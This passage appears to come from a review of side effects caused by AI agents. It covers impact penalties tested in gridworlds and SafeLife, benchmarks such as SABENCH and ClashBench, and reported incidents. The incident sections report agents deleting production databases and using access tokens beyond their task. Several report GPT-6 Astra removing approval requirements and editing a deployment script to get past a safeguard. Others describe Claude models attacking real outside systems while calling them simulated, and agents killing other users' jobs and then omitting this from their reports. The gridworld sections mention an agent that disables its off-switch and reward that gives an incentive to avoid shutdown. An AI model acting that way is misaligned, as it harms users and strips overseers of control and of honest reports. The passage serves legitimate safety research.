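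Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want the agent to do it. Lindner and colleagues distinguish undoing a step the agent took toward its goal, such as opening the door, from undoing the result itself, such as saving the vase. Neither inaction baseline makes this distinction. Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent for as long as its task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh real damage. Many tasks also have no clear finish, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. These are good objections, and they all apply to the storage agent.

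### Tests in toy worlds

Researchers first tested the penalties in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of the three baselines with three measures: simple reachability of the baseline state, relative reachability and attainable utility. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. In addition to the boards with the sushi and the vase on the belt, they used one where the agent has to push a box out of its way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side.

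Scores ranged from 0, for the unwanted behavior, to 1. On the sushi board, relative reachability and attainable utility with a starting-state baseline both scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. On the box board, simple reachability scored 0 with every baseline, because both ways of moving the box are irreversible and it penalizes them equally. Relative reachability and attainable utility did well on all three boards with the stepwise inaction baseline.

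These scores reflect a favorable choice of $\beta$. For each penalty and board, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values and kept the one that performed best by the designer's true preferences, including those hidden from the agent. A designer who could measure those preferences would hardly need the penalty. The tests therefore show how well a penalty can work with the right weight, but not whether a designer would find that weight.

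Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability in five gridworlds, one for each behavior they wanted to prevent. Their version of relative reachability used an inaction baseline and penalized only losses of reachability.

| Unwanted behavior | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes a crate into a corner | Occurs | Avoided | Avoided |
| Bumps into a person | Occurs | Avoided | Avoided |
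| Disables its off-switch | Occurs | Occurs | Avoided |
| Rescues a vase, then puts it back on the belt | Avoided | Occurs | Avoided |
| Blocks a pallet on its way to a person | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

The last two rows test for harm that a penalty can introduce, so the agent without a penalty passes both. A version of AUP with a starting-state baseline blocked the pallet. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized gains. The comparison is therefore mostly evidence about the choice of baseline and whether to penalize gains.

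AUP's perfect record also depended on a perfect model of the board, which let the agent look nine steps ahead. Without the model, it disabled its off-switch. The penalty's weight, $\beta$, also affected whether the agent finished the task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and the agent could achieve nothing after that, so the fraction in the penalty was 1. Finishing was therefore worth $1 - \beta$, and an agent with a weight above 1 never finished.

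The future-tasks method that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 turns the penalty into a bonus. Side effects matter, on this view, because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. In a world without chance, the agent receives at the end of its task

$$\beta \sum_i F(i)\, \min\big(V_i(s_T),\, V_i(s'_T)\big),$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is to reach state $i$, and $V_i$ is how well the agent could do it from its actual state $s_T$ or from the baseline $s'_T$. The minimum removes any gain from interference, since the agent gets no credit for tasks that would have been impossible anyway. In the four-state example, with all four goals equally likely, a broken vase costs $0.5\beta$, the same as before.

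They compared it with a plain bonus for being able to return to the starting state. The first column counts interference per episode, and the others count side effects.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2 boxes, 2 coins | 3 boxes, 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
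| Future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

On the coin boards, the agent collects coins and may trap boxes against walls on the way. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent could not earn the bonus for returning to the starting state after collecting one, and it trapped every box. The exact future-tasks method ran out of memory with three boxes. A neural network estimate did not, but the agent using it trapped about a third of the boxes.

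### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a much harder test from Conway's Game of Life. On the game's grid, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. One careless move can therefore destroy a pattern many cells across. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or for clearing away red cells. Fragile green patterns are often in the way, and destroying them does not affect the reward.

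Wainwright and Eckersley scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Some levels contain spawners, which create new cells at random, so the board could have ended up in many different states without the agent. They therefore compared averages over 1,000 states with the agent and 1,000 without.

Agents with no penalty caused 30–50% less damage after early training because they stopped wandering. They then became much better at their tasks without becoming any safer. This fits the view of Lindner and colleagues that some side effects come from the objective rather than clumsiness.

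A simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state reduced the damage on still boards, but it also reduced task performance somewhat, and the agents remained far from safe. The penalty did much worse on boards with spawners, because agents destroyed the spawners to keep the board as it had been. Krakovna and colleagues had designed the sushi board to provoke this kind of interference, but here it appeared in a world with much richer dynamics, so the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

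In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tested AUP on SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The researchers did not design this number to represent green cells or any other particular feature. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

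| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Clear red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns among spawners | 111% | 39% |

This is the best result for an impact penalty in a large world from that period. Turner and colleagues adjusted the method's settings on the first task only, so the other three are a fairer test. But they evaluated the agents on the same eight boards used for training, and side effects tended to increase when they trained on more boards. On the two tasks in the middle rows, the simple starting-state penalty left fewer side effects than AUP, although its agents earned less reward. The AUP agent stopped moving when the weight was too high.

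It is also unclear why a single meaningless auxiliary reward works so well. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern reduces what an agent can achieve for most goals at once, as in the four-state example. But the results with four or eight auxiliary rewards surprised them, because using more had helped in the gridworlds.

### Judgements that the penalty leaves to the designer

Impact regularization is appealing because it is meant to work without anyone having to say which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues argue that designers still have to make this judgement when they choose the baseline, the measure and the weight.

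Using inaction as the baseline assumes that doing nothing is safe. That is true of a cleaning robot, but an agent driving a car will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, the stepwise baseline includes a crash at every moment, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in a car that would have been wrecked anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley add that letting go of the wheel might seem to be the least disruptive action. An expert could write a safer baseline, such as following the road, but would need a separate one for each kind of task.

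Choosing an impact measure requires a judgement about what matters. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized by $\beta$ for each tonne of waste. Suppose one reaction makes 10 tonnes of product and 1 tonne of poison, and another makes 10 tonnes of product and 3 tonnes of oxygen. If each tonne of product adds 1 to the reward, the poisonous reaction scores $10 - \beta$ and the harmless one $10 - 3\beta$. The agent prefers the poisonous reaction for any $\beta$ between 0 and 10, and above 10 it shuts the plant. Since no choice of $\beta$ fixes this, the designer has to specify in the measure that oxygen is harmless, and working out which wastes are poisonous is already part of a hazard study. The same penalty would also discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

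AUP lets a designer include such knowledge through the auxiliary rewards, but those rewards then have to cover everything that matters, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

The weight is hard to set because the useful range can be narrow. A common procedure is to start with a high $\beta$, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does its job. In the vase and omelette example, this works if the designer tries $\beta = 1$, but lowering it from 3 directly to 0.1 would turn an idle robot into one that breaks vases. In a chaotic world there may be no useful range. If every ordinary movement eventually changes the weather, a powerful enough model will predict a large impact from anything the agent does, and a weight low enough to let the agent move may also be low enough to permit serious harm. Better prediction can therefore make this kind of penalty less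 useful unless the measure separates the changes people care about from the rest.

### Changes to what people know

Reversible changes can do harm too. If a robot puts the plates in a different cupboard, it can move them back, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is zero. But the person who comes to lay the table doesn't know where they are. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) gives that name to changes in what people or other agents know or believe. The result can be a false belief, ignorance, or even a true belief, as when a robot spoils a surprise party.

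Klassen and colleagues added a term to the robot's reward for the return that a person arriving later could expect, given what that person had and had not seen. They tested this in a simulated kitchen where the person could not see into closed cupboards or watch the robot work.

- A robot with an ordinary reward put all the dishes and utensils in the nearest cupboard. The person lost 7 points searching for the dishes, and a person who would look in only one cupboard never finished.
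- On its shortest route, the robot knocked over a sign warning of a wet floor. The person slipped and lost 10 points.
- The robot left open a cupboard that held expired food. The person saw the food, ate it and lost 8 points.

With the new reward, the robot put things back, walked round the sign and closed the cupboard, and the person lost nothing. The robot scored one to four points lower as a result. It had to take account of what the person could see, because when it assumed that the person saw everything, it still knocked over the sign and left the food in view.

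The experiments show that the idea can work when the robot has a good model of the person. Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible behaviors by hand, and learning them from real people would be much harder. Their method would also ignore a false belief that did not lower the person's score. For the storage agent, these side effects could matter more than lost data. It could move 10,000 files, a change it can undo in a minute, and the staff would spend the morning thinking they had lost their work.

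The method extends *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), which rewards an agent for the returns others can expect. Most earlier measures consider only what the agent can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper about training networks to care for others, raises this objection to both AUP and the future-tasks method. An agent with administrator rights could lock an employee out of a folder without losing any of its own options, because it can unlock the folder at any time. The paper instead proposes limiting the agent to actions that are acceptable for the people they affect, then letting it choose among those according to its objective.

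### Asking which changes people allow

An agent could also ask the user which side effects are acceptable. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) start from the rule that an agent may change only the features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a building with doors, boxes and a carpet. It can ask whether it may change some of these, but people will answer only so many questions, so it has to choose them well.

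The agent picks the question that minimizes its largest possible regret, a criterion called minimax regret. Regret is how far the agent falls short of what it could have achieved if it had known all the permissions.

Suppose the storage agent may ask one question. Deleting old backups would save 20% of the bill, and compressing logs would save 5%. If the agent asks about the backups, the most it can miss is the 5 points from compressing the logs, had it known that was allowed. If it asks about the logs, it could miss 20 points. It asks about the backups because that keeps its worst-case regret, the savings it misses, smaller. Zhang and colleagues found a method that chooses such questions much faster than a more exhaustive search does, and chooses better ones than the best known rule of thumb. Their 2020 follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers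 an agent that has no plan it knows to be safe. The agent asks about as few changes as possible until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

This handles the egg and the vase properly, because the user can allow one and forbid the other. It also treats silence as a refusal, which is much safer than treating it as indifference. But the agent can ask only about features in its description of the world. If the description includes the backups but not a contract that requires the company to keep them, the user may approve a change to the backups without thinking of the contract. The user also needs to understand the consequences of a change before approving it, and working these out can be the hardest part of a hazard study.

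*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) takes a related approach, in which the agent learns from users' feedback which of its actions cause unforeseen damage, such as dirtying a rug by pushing a box across it. The paper also considers changing the surroundings to suit the agent. Moving the rug may well be the easiest solution, but someone must first identify the risk to it.

### Penalties for language-model agents

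Developers of language models already use a form of regularization, but it constrains changes in the agent's behavior rather than its impact on the world. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning often keeps a model close to its pretrained version. This can stop an agent from finding strange and destructive ways to earn reward, but it doesn't help if the pretrained model would also have deleted the backups. It also limits how useful the agent can become.

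Other developers try to limit irreversible actions without calculating impact. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, which lets providers label their tools as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory. The paper also mentions separate guards, such as POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse, and Progent, which gives each tool call only the permissions it needs. These measures are practical because they don't require a model of the whole environment. But a label describes only the tool, and side effects also depend on where the agent uses it. For example, moving a file is harmless unless another program reads that file every night.

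*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because advanced agents work in environments they cannot fully observe. SafeLife is a partial exception, since its agents saw only the area around them. The argument still holds for the storage agent, which cannot see the company's contracts or what its employees believe.

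Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid the problem by not measuring the state of the world at all. Their method borrows the form of AUP's penalty. An agent proposes several actions and gives each a score $U(s,a)$ for usefulness. A group of overseers, which can be weaker language models, also score each action. The penalty is how far their scores differ from those they give a cautious default action $a_0$:

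$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|.$$

The system takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \beta_t \Delta(s,a)$. It also adjusts the weight as it goes, so nobody has to guess it in advance:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it did not, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to undo the increase from one harmful action, so the weight settles where about one action in 20 does harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed $\alpha$, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires that the default action is always harmless and that the overseers'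 scores distinguish every other action from it.

They tested the method on 300 real bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough patch, a medium one and a minimal one, with the minimal patch as the default. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten overseers, each a call to the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, then reviewed every patch alongside four random files from the project. The last column below is calculated from their figures. It shows the share of bugs a system would solve if it ignored the overseers and chose at random between the thorough and minimal patches, picking the thorough one just often enough to accept the same share of flaws as the method.

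| Setting | Flawed patches accepted | Bugs solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| $\alpha = 0.10$ | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| $\alpha = 0.25$ | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The method kept the rate of harm within about four percentage points of the target in every row. But the overseers contributed little, as their scores gained at most 1.2 points over random choice, or about four bugs in 300. Most of the safety came from choosing weaker patches more often rather than from recognizing the flawed ones. Stronger overseers, or ones that saw more relevant files, might do better.

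The results were more encouraging in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. In one game, an agent without the penalty chose avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% with no loss of reward (55.5). With a target of 5%, the reward fell to 39.5 and the rate was 6.2%, slightly above the target. Overman and Bayati attribute this excess to the short run of 100 steps, since the guarantee allows a higher rate at first. However, they gave the system the safest action in advance by defining the default in each situation as the action with the fewest violations.

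Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes because it controls an average. A company that would accept one flawed patch in 20 would not accept losing its accounts once every 20 months. The method also needs someone to recognize harm. Feedback can arrive late, but the delay must have a limit. If the storage agent deletes records that a contract requires the company to keep, and nobody notices, each deletion counts as harmless and lowers the weight for the next one.

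## Side effects observed in language-model agents

Since 2025, agents with tools similar to those of the hypothetical agent that cuts a storage bill have deleted real databases and broken into companies' systems. Researchers and developers have also begun to measure how often agents make changes that nobody requested. Their figures range from less than 0.1% to more than 60%, mostly because they count different things.

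### Changes that nobody authorized

*Task Success Is Not Enough* takes the most direct approach. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers list the changes that the user has authorized. A program then compares this list with the changes the agent made. If $W$ is the set of changes made and $A$ the set of authorized changes, the collateral damage is

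$$W \setminus A,$$

which means everything in $W$ that is not in $A$. Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the company also has an internal ticket about the same outage. If the agent replies and then adds a comment to the ticket, the comment is collateral damage.

The researchers ran 11 models once on each task. The models met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2%. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change.

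That last figure overstates the problem. In 45 of the tasks, the request is deliberately ambiguous. For example, the user asks the agent to forward an email, and two emails fit the description. The agent should ask which one, so any change it makes before asking counts as a violation. But these tasks have no goal for the program to check, so it marks every run of them as successful. On the other 156 tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The published rates imply that of the 337 runs with violations, about 192 were on ambiguous tasks and about 85 were on other tasks that the agent failed. In the remaining 60 or so, the agent did what the user wanted but also made an unauthorized change.

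The ambiguous tasks are still relevant because an instruction to cut a storage bill by 30% is ambiguous too. The models were instructed to ask when a request was unclear, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of runs on these tasks. Violations were also about twice as common for targets that belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, as for standalone targets. A high success rate did not guarantee few unauthorized changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the goal about 88% of the time, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

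### Finishing one task by breaking another

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClashBench*, studied a narrower kind of side effect. In each of their 268 cases, an existing task already holds something the agent needs, such as graphics memory, a file lock or a meeting room. If the existing task uses an amount $C_A$ of a resource, the new task needs $C_B$, and the total is $C_R$, the two conflict when

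$$C_A + C_B > C_R.$$

Xie and colleagues gave agents a new task that needed a resource an existing task was using, much as the reactor and the distillation column both needed cooling water on a hot day. They first confirmed that the new task failed or slowed down while the existing task was running, and succeeded once the existing task released the resource. They then tested 17 models through three common coding tools. The agents had the technical means to stop the existing task, but nobody had told them they were allowed to.

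In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the existing task failed. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max. For example, GPT-5.5, asked to start a training job, killed a program that was using the graphics processor, and Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's regular meeting to get a room for a client. Both reported only that they had done what the user asked.

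The agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in about two thirds of those they deliberately interfered with the existing task. Adding a one-sentence request to avoid affecting existing work reduced the rate at which they broke it by only about six percentage points, to 38.2%. In 31.9% of the takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the agent's final message to the user mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

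Every case in the benchmark contains a conflict, so the 44.5% rate doesn't show how often agents break something in ordinary work. If one ordinary task in 1,000 contained a conflict, the same behaviour would do damage in about one task in 2,200. Xie and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test for this reason.

Older benchmarks are less useful here. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) found unsafe behaviour in 49% of the tasks where safety was at stake for Claude Sonnet 4 and in 73% for o3-mini. Both models are several generations old, and the benchmark mixes ordinary requests with malicious ones, so these figures are not rates of side effects. OS-Harm (Kuntz et al., 2025) also covers more than side effects, because its definition of harm includes breaking acceptable-use policies as well as damaging security, privacy or data. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) adopts this definition, although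 *Spike-Killer* (2026) describes OS-Harm as testing whether agents can do harm when the request is not overtly malicious.

*SEAM* (2026) tests for harm that someone can see only by combining two facts that are harmless on their own. For example, an agent might see a lunch order on one screen and a guest's allergy on another. All the requests are ordinary, and a careful human assistant would recognize the hazards.

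### Developers' own tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, sales and project management. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to get the user's approval. Here are some results for Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

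| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

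Users get the policy by default. It more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's, so most of Astra's improvement must come from the model itself. The zeros for destructive actions are encouraging, though they don't rule out a low rate. An agent that destroys something in 1% of such tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 of them without destroying anything.

OpenAI also estimated how Astra would behave in its employees' ordinary coding work. It took 54,218 past tasks and had Astra replace only the last turn of each conversation, using simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of these, about one in 1,600, for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Sol received 73 such flags. In one case, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to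 read Slack messages. In another, it set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, enabled every action available in the connected systems, and removed the approval requirement for each action.

One in 1,600 is a low rate, but a company that gave Astra 10,000 tasks a day would have about six such cases daily. The estimate could also be too low, because replacing only the last turn probably leaves out damage that builds up over a long job, and the monitor can miss cases. In 9.6% of the runs, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, which may have affected its behavior.

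Anthropic's models have improved as well. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test of destructive actions in production, the live systems that customers use. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 8.2% and Mythos Preview 0.8%. A score can therefore go out of date within one or two model versions. The SABENCH results, which include Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are probably already too high for the best current models. The ClashBench results are more recent but do not include Astra.

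The improvement has not been steady, though. Anthropic reported substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions from Opus 4.8 than from Opus 4.7. In its tests, the later Mythos 5 did roughly as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that the model still sometimes took destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that there were signs inside the model that it recognized these actions as transgressions.

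### Two deleted databases

On the night of February 26, 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the platform that DataTalks.Club uses for its online courses. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer in charge, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). He was using the agent with Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud systems and keeps a record of what it has built.

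1. Grigorev was adding a new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had recently changed computers and left Terraform's record on the old one. Without it, Terraform began to build everything again, and he stopped it partway.
3. He asked Claude to delete the new duplicates and leave the real platform alone.
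4. While Claude was doing this, he copied the old record across so that Claude could use it for comparison. Claude unpacked it, and it replaced the current record. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude ran into trouble deleting the duplicates and switched to a single command that tells Terraform to destroy everything on its record. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run.
6. The record now listed the real platform. Terraform deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups with it.

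Amazon's engineers found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored the database about 24 hours later. The loss began with a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which Fortune (2026) identifies as the cause, but that mistake alone only produced duplicates. For the deletion to happen, the records also had to be swapped and Claude had to continue without checking which one was in use. Terraform worked correctly throughout, but the agent's process model, in STPA's terms, was wrong.

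The company PocketOS lost its database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, says that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it had a problem with its login details. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. According to Crane's statement in the AI Incident Database, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

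The agent needed an access token to delete the volume and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete data, according to The Daily WTF. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the hosting company, reports that the token gave access to the customer's entire account. A person who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the interface the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same delay to that interface.

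In a better-known case from July 2025, during a code freeze meant to prevent any changes, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) relies largely on the customer's social media posts, so less is known about the causes than for the two deletions in 2026.

In both 2026 cases, people at the hosting company repaired the damage. Agents might eventually do some of these repairs themselves. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests them on 50 situations in which an agent has done harm, for example by exposing personal data or misconfiguring part of a system.

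### A simulation connected to the internet

The most closely studied incidents happened during safety tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret from it. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access on.

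Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It got onto the real internet and published harmful software there to reach its fictional target. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

In its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had revised this view. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems, while the model had clearly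 said so for 1% of them during the incident.

The researchers also replayed parts of the transcript with edited evidence. When they added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

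The effect of reminders faded within a few turns. The model stopped 90% of the time when the last message said that only the systems named in the task were in scope, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since that reminder. A correct instruction at the start of a job may therefore give little protection hours later.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the company's name resembled the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. Anthropic describes the models' behaviour as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no sign that they had goals beyond the task.

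In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so it's hard to know what they would do on the real internet. According to OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of simulated exercises that did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions said it was.

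### Five pathways

These cases follow five main pathways from an agent's action to a loss. Some resemble the gridworld problems that researchers used to test impact penalties.

| Pathway | Example | Closest gridworld problem |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong belief about the surroundings | Claude deletes the real course platform as if it were a duplicate | None |
| Permissions wider than the task | An agent uses a token for web domains to delete a database | None |
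| A short cut that damages something unmentioned | An agent kills a running program to free a graphics processor | The short route that breaks a vase |
| An effect through other people or systems | Moving a meeting sends new invitations to outside partners | Taking sushi from a customer, in part |
| An effect that appears later | An hourly helper keeps permissions it doesn't need | Putting a vase on a conveyor belt |

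The short cut is the closest match, because in both the gridworld and ClashBench the agent reaches its goal sooner by destroying something not mentioned in its task. The gridworld agent has no information about what the vase is worth to anyone, whereas the language models often recognized that somebody else was using the resource and took it anyway. According to *Section 4a* of the notes on Claude Mythos Preview's system card, an early version of that model did something similar when a user asked it to end one evaluation and it ended everyone's.

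Wrong beliefs have no real counterpart in the gridworld experiments, because researchers usually gave the agent a correct model of the board or let it practise there many times. An impact penalty would not have helped Claude much at DataTalks.Club, because an agent that expects a command to remove only some hour-old duplicates will calculate a small penalty for running it.

Permissions are missing from the gridworlds because an agent there can move and push but never finds anything that gives it new actions. The PocketOS agent found a token that did, which people had created for another purpose and left in a file, and this token was the source of the danger. Unusually, someone could have closed this pathway without predicting the agent's plans, by limiting what the token could do.

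The sushi world partly represents side effects that occur through other people. Its customer stays at the end of the belt and eats the sushi if it arrives, whereas someone who receives an unexpected invitation may cancel a flight or complain to a manager. About half of the violations in SABENCH were visible outside the workspace. The benchmark records that a message was sent, but the harm depends on how the recipients respond.

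Evidence is scarcest for side effects that appear after a task ends. Benchmarks usually score an agent when it finishes, so they would miss a deleted file that nobody needs until the end of the year. The hourly helper shows how a delayed effect could arise, although OpenAI flagged the excess permissions and did not report any later damage. The storage agent could easily cause this kind of harm by moving records to a cheaper service that erases them after 90 days.

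A single case can combine several pathways. The PocketOS agent took a shortcut, which was possible only because the token's permissions were too broad. Removing either the shortcut or the excess permissions would have saved the database, as with two events under an AND gate in a fault tree. None of the cases involves interference or offsetting, and the accounts contain no mention of an impact penalty that could have caused either.

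### Misuse, incompetence and unclear cases

In misuse, the user wants the harm. The deletions were not misuse, since neither Grigorev nor PocketOS wanted to lose a database. The cybersecurity incidents are harder to classify because the instructions asked for an attack. They are best seen as side effects, since the task was to break into a fictional target, not to harm real companies. But Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely unless someone asks the model to carry out a cyberattack, so the incidents are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a storage bill.

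A useful test for incompetence is whether a more skilful agent with the same objective would have done the same thing. An agent that replies to the wrong customer has failed at its task. The agent in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, which also deleted a year of lecture notes, probably failed in the same way. Greater skill would prevent both errors, but it would not stop an agent from killing a program to free a graphics processor, and might help it find the program faster. Lindner and colleagues would count only this last case as a side effect.

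The DataTalks.Club deletion falls between these. A more careful agent would have read the list of what it was about to destroy, so incompetence played a part. But checking takes time, and an agent whose only objective is to finish the clean-up has little reason to check. The Mythos 5 case is even harder to classify, because copies of the model could tell that most of the evidence came from real systems, so the model was able to avoid the mistake but did not.

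It can also be unclear whether a change was part of the task. One user asked GPT-6 Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them directly from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception. OpenAI's monitor flagged the edit as serious misbehaviour. The user might reply that they had asked for unreviewed code to be deployed, which was impossible without getting past the safeguard. SABENCH settles such questions by listing, before the agent starts, what the user has authorized, but such lists are rare outside benchmarks.

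Many news stories give too little detail to classify the incidents they describe. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition's next season. Without knowing what the agent was trying to do and what access it had, nobody can tell whether better skills, narrower permissions or a different objective would have prevented the deletion.

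## Hazard studies carried out on AI systems

Engineers and researchers have carried out hazard studies on robots, vehicles, medical software, a code-writing model and, most recently, language-model agents. None of the studies described here compared its list of hazards with later incidents, so they give no completeness figure like the ones for chemical plants. They do show what analysts had to change in HAZOP and STPA, and which parts of the systems the analysts examined.

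### Robots that work beside people

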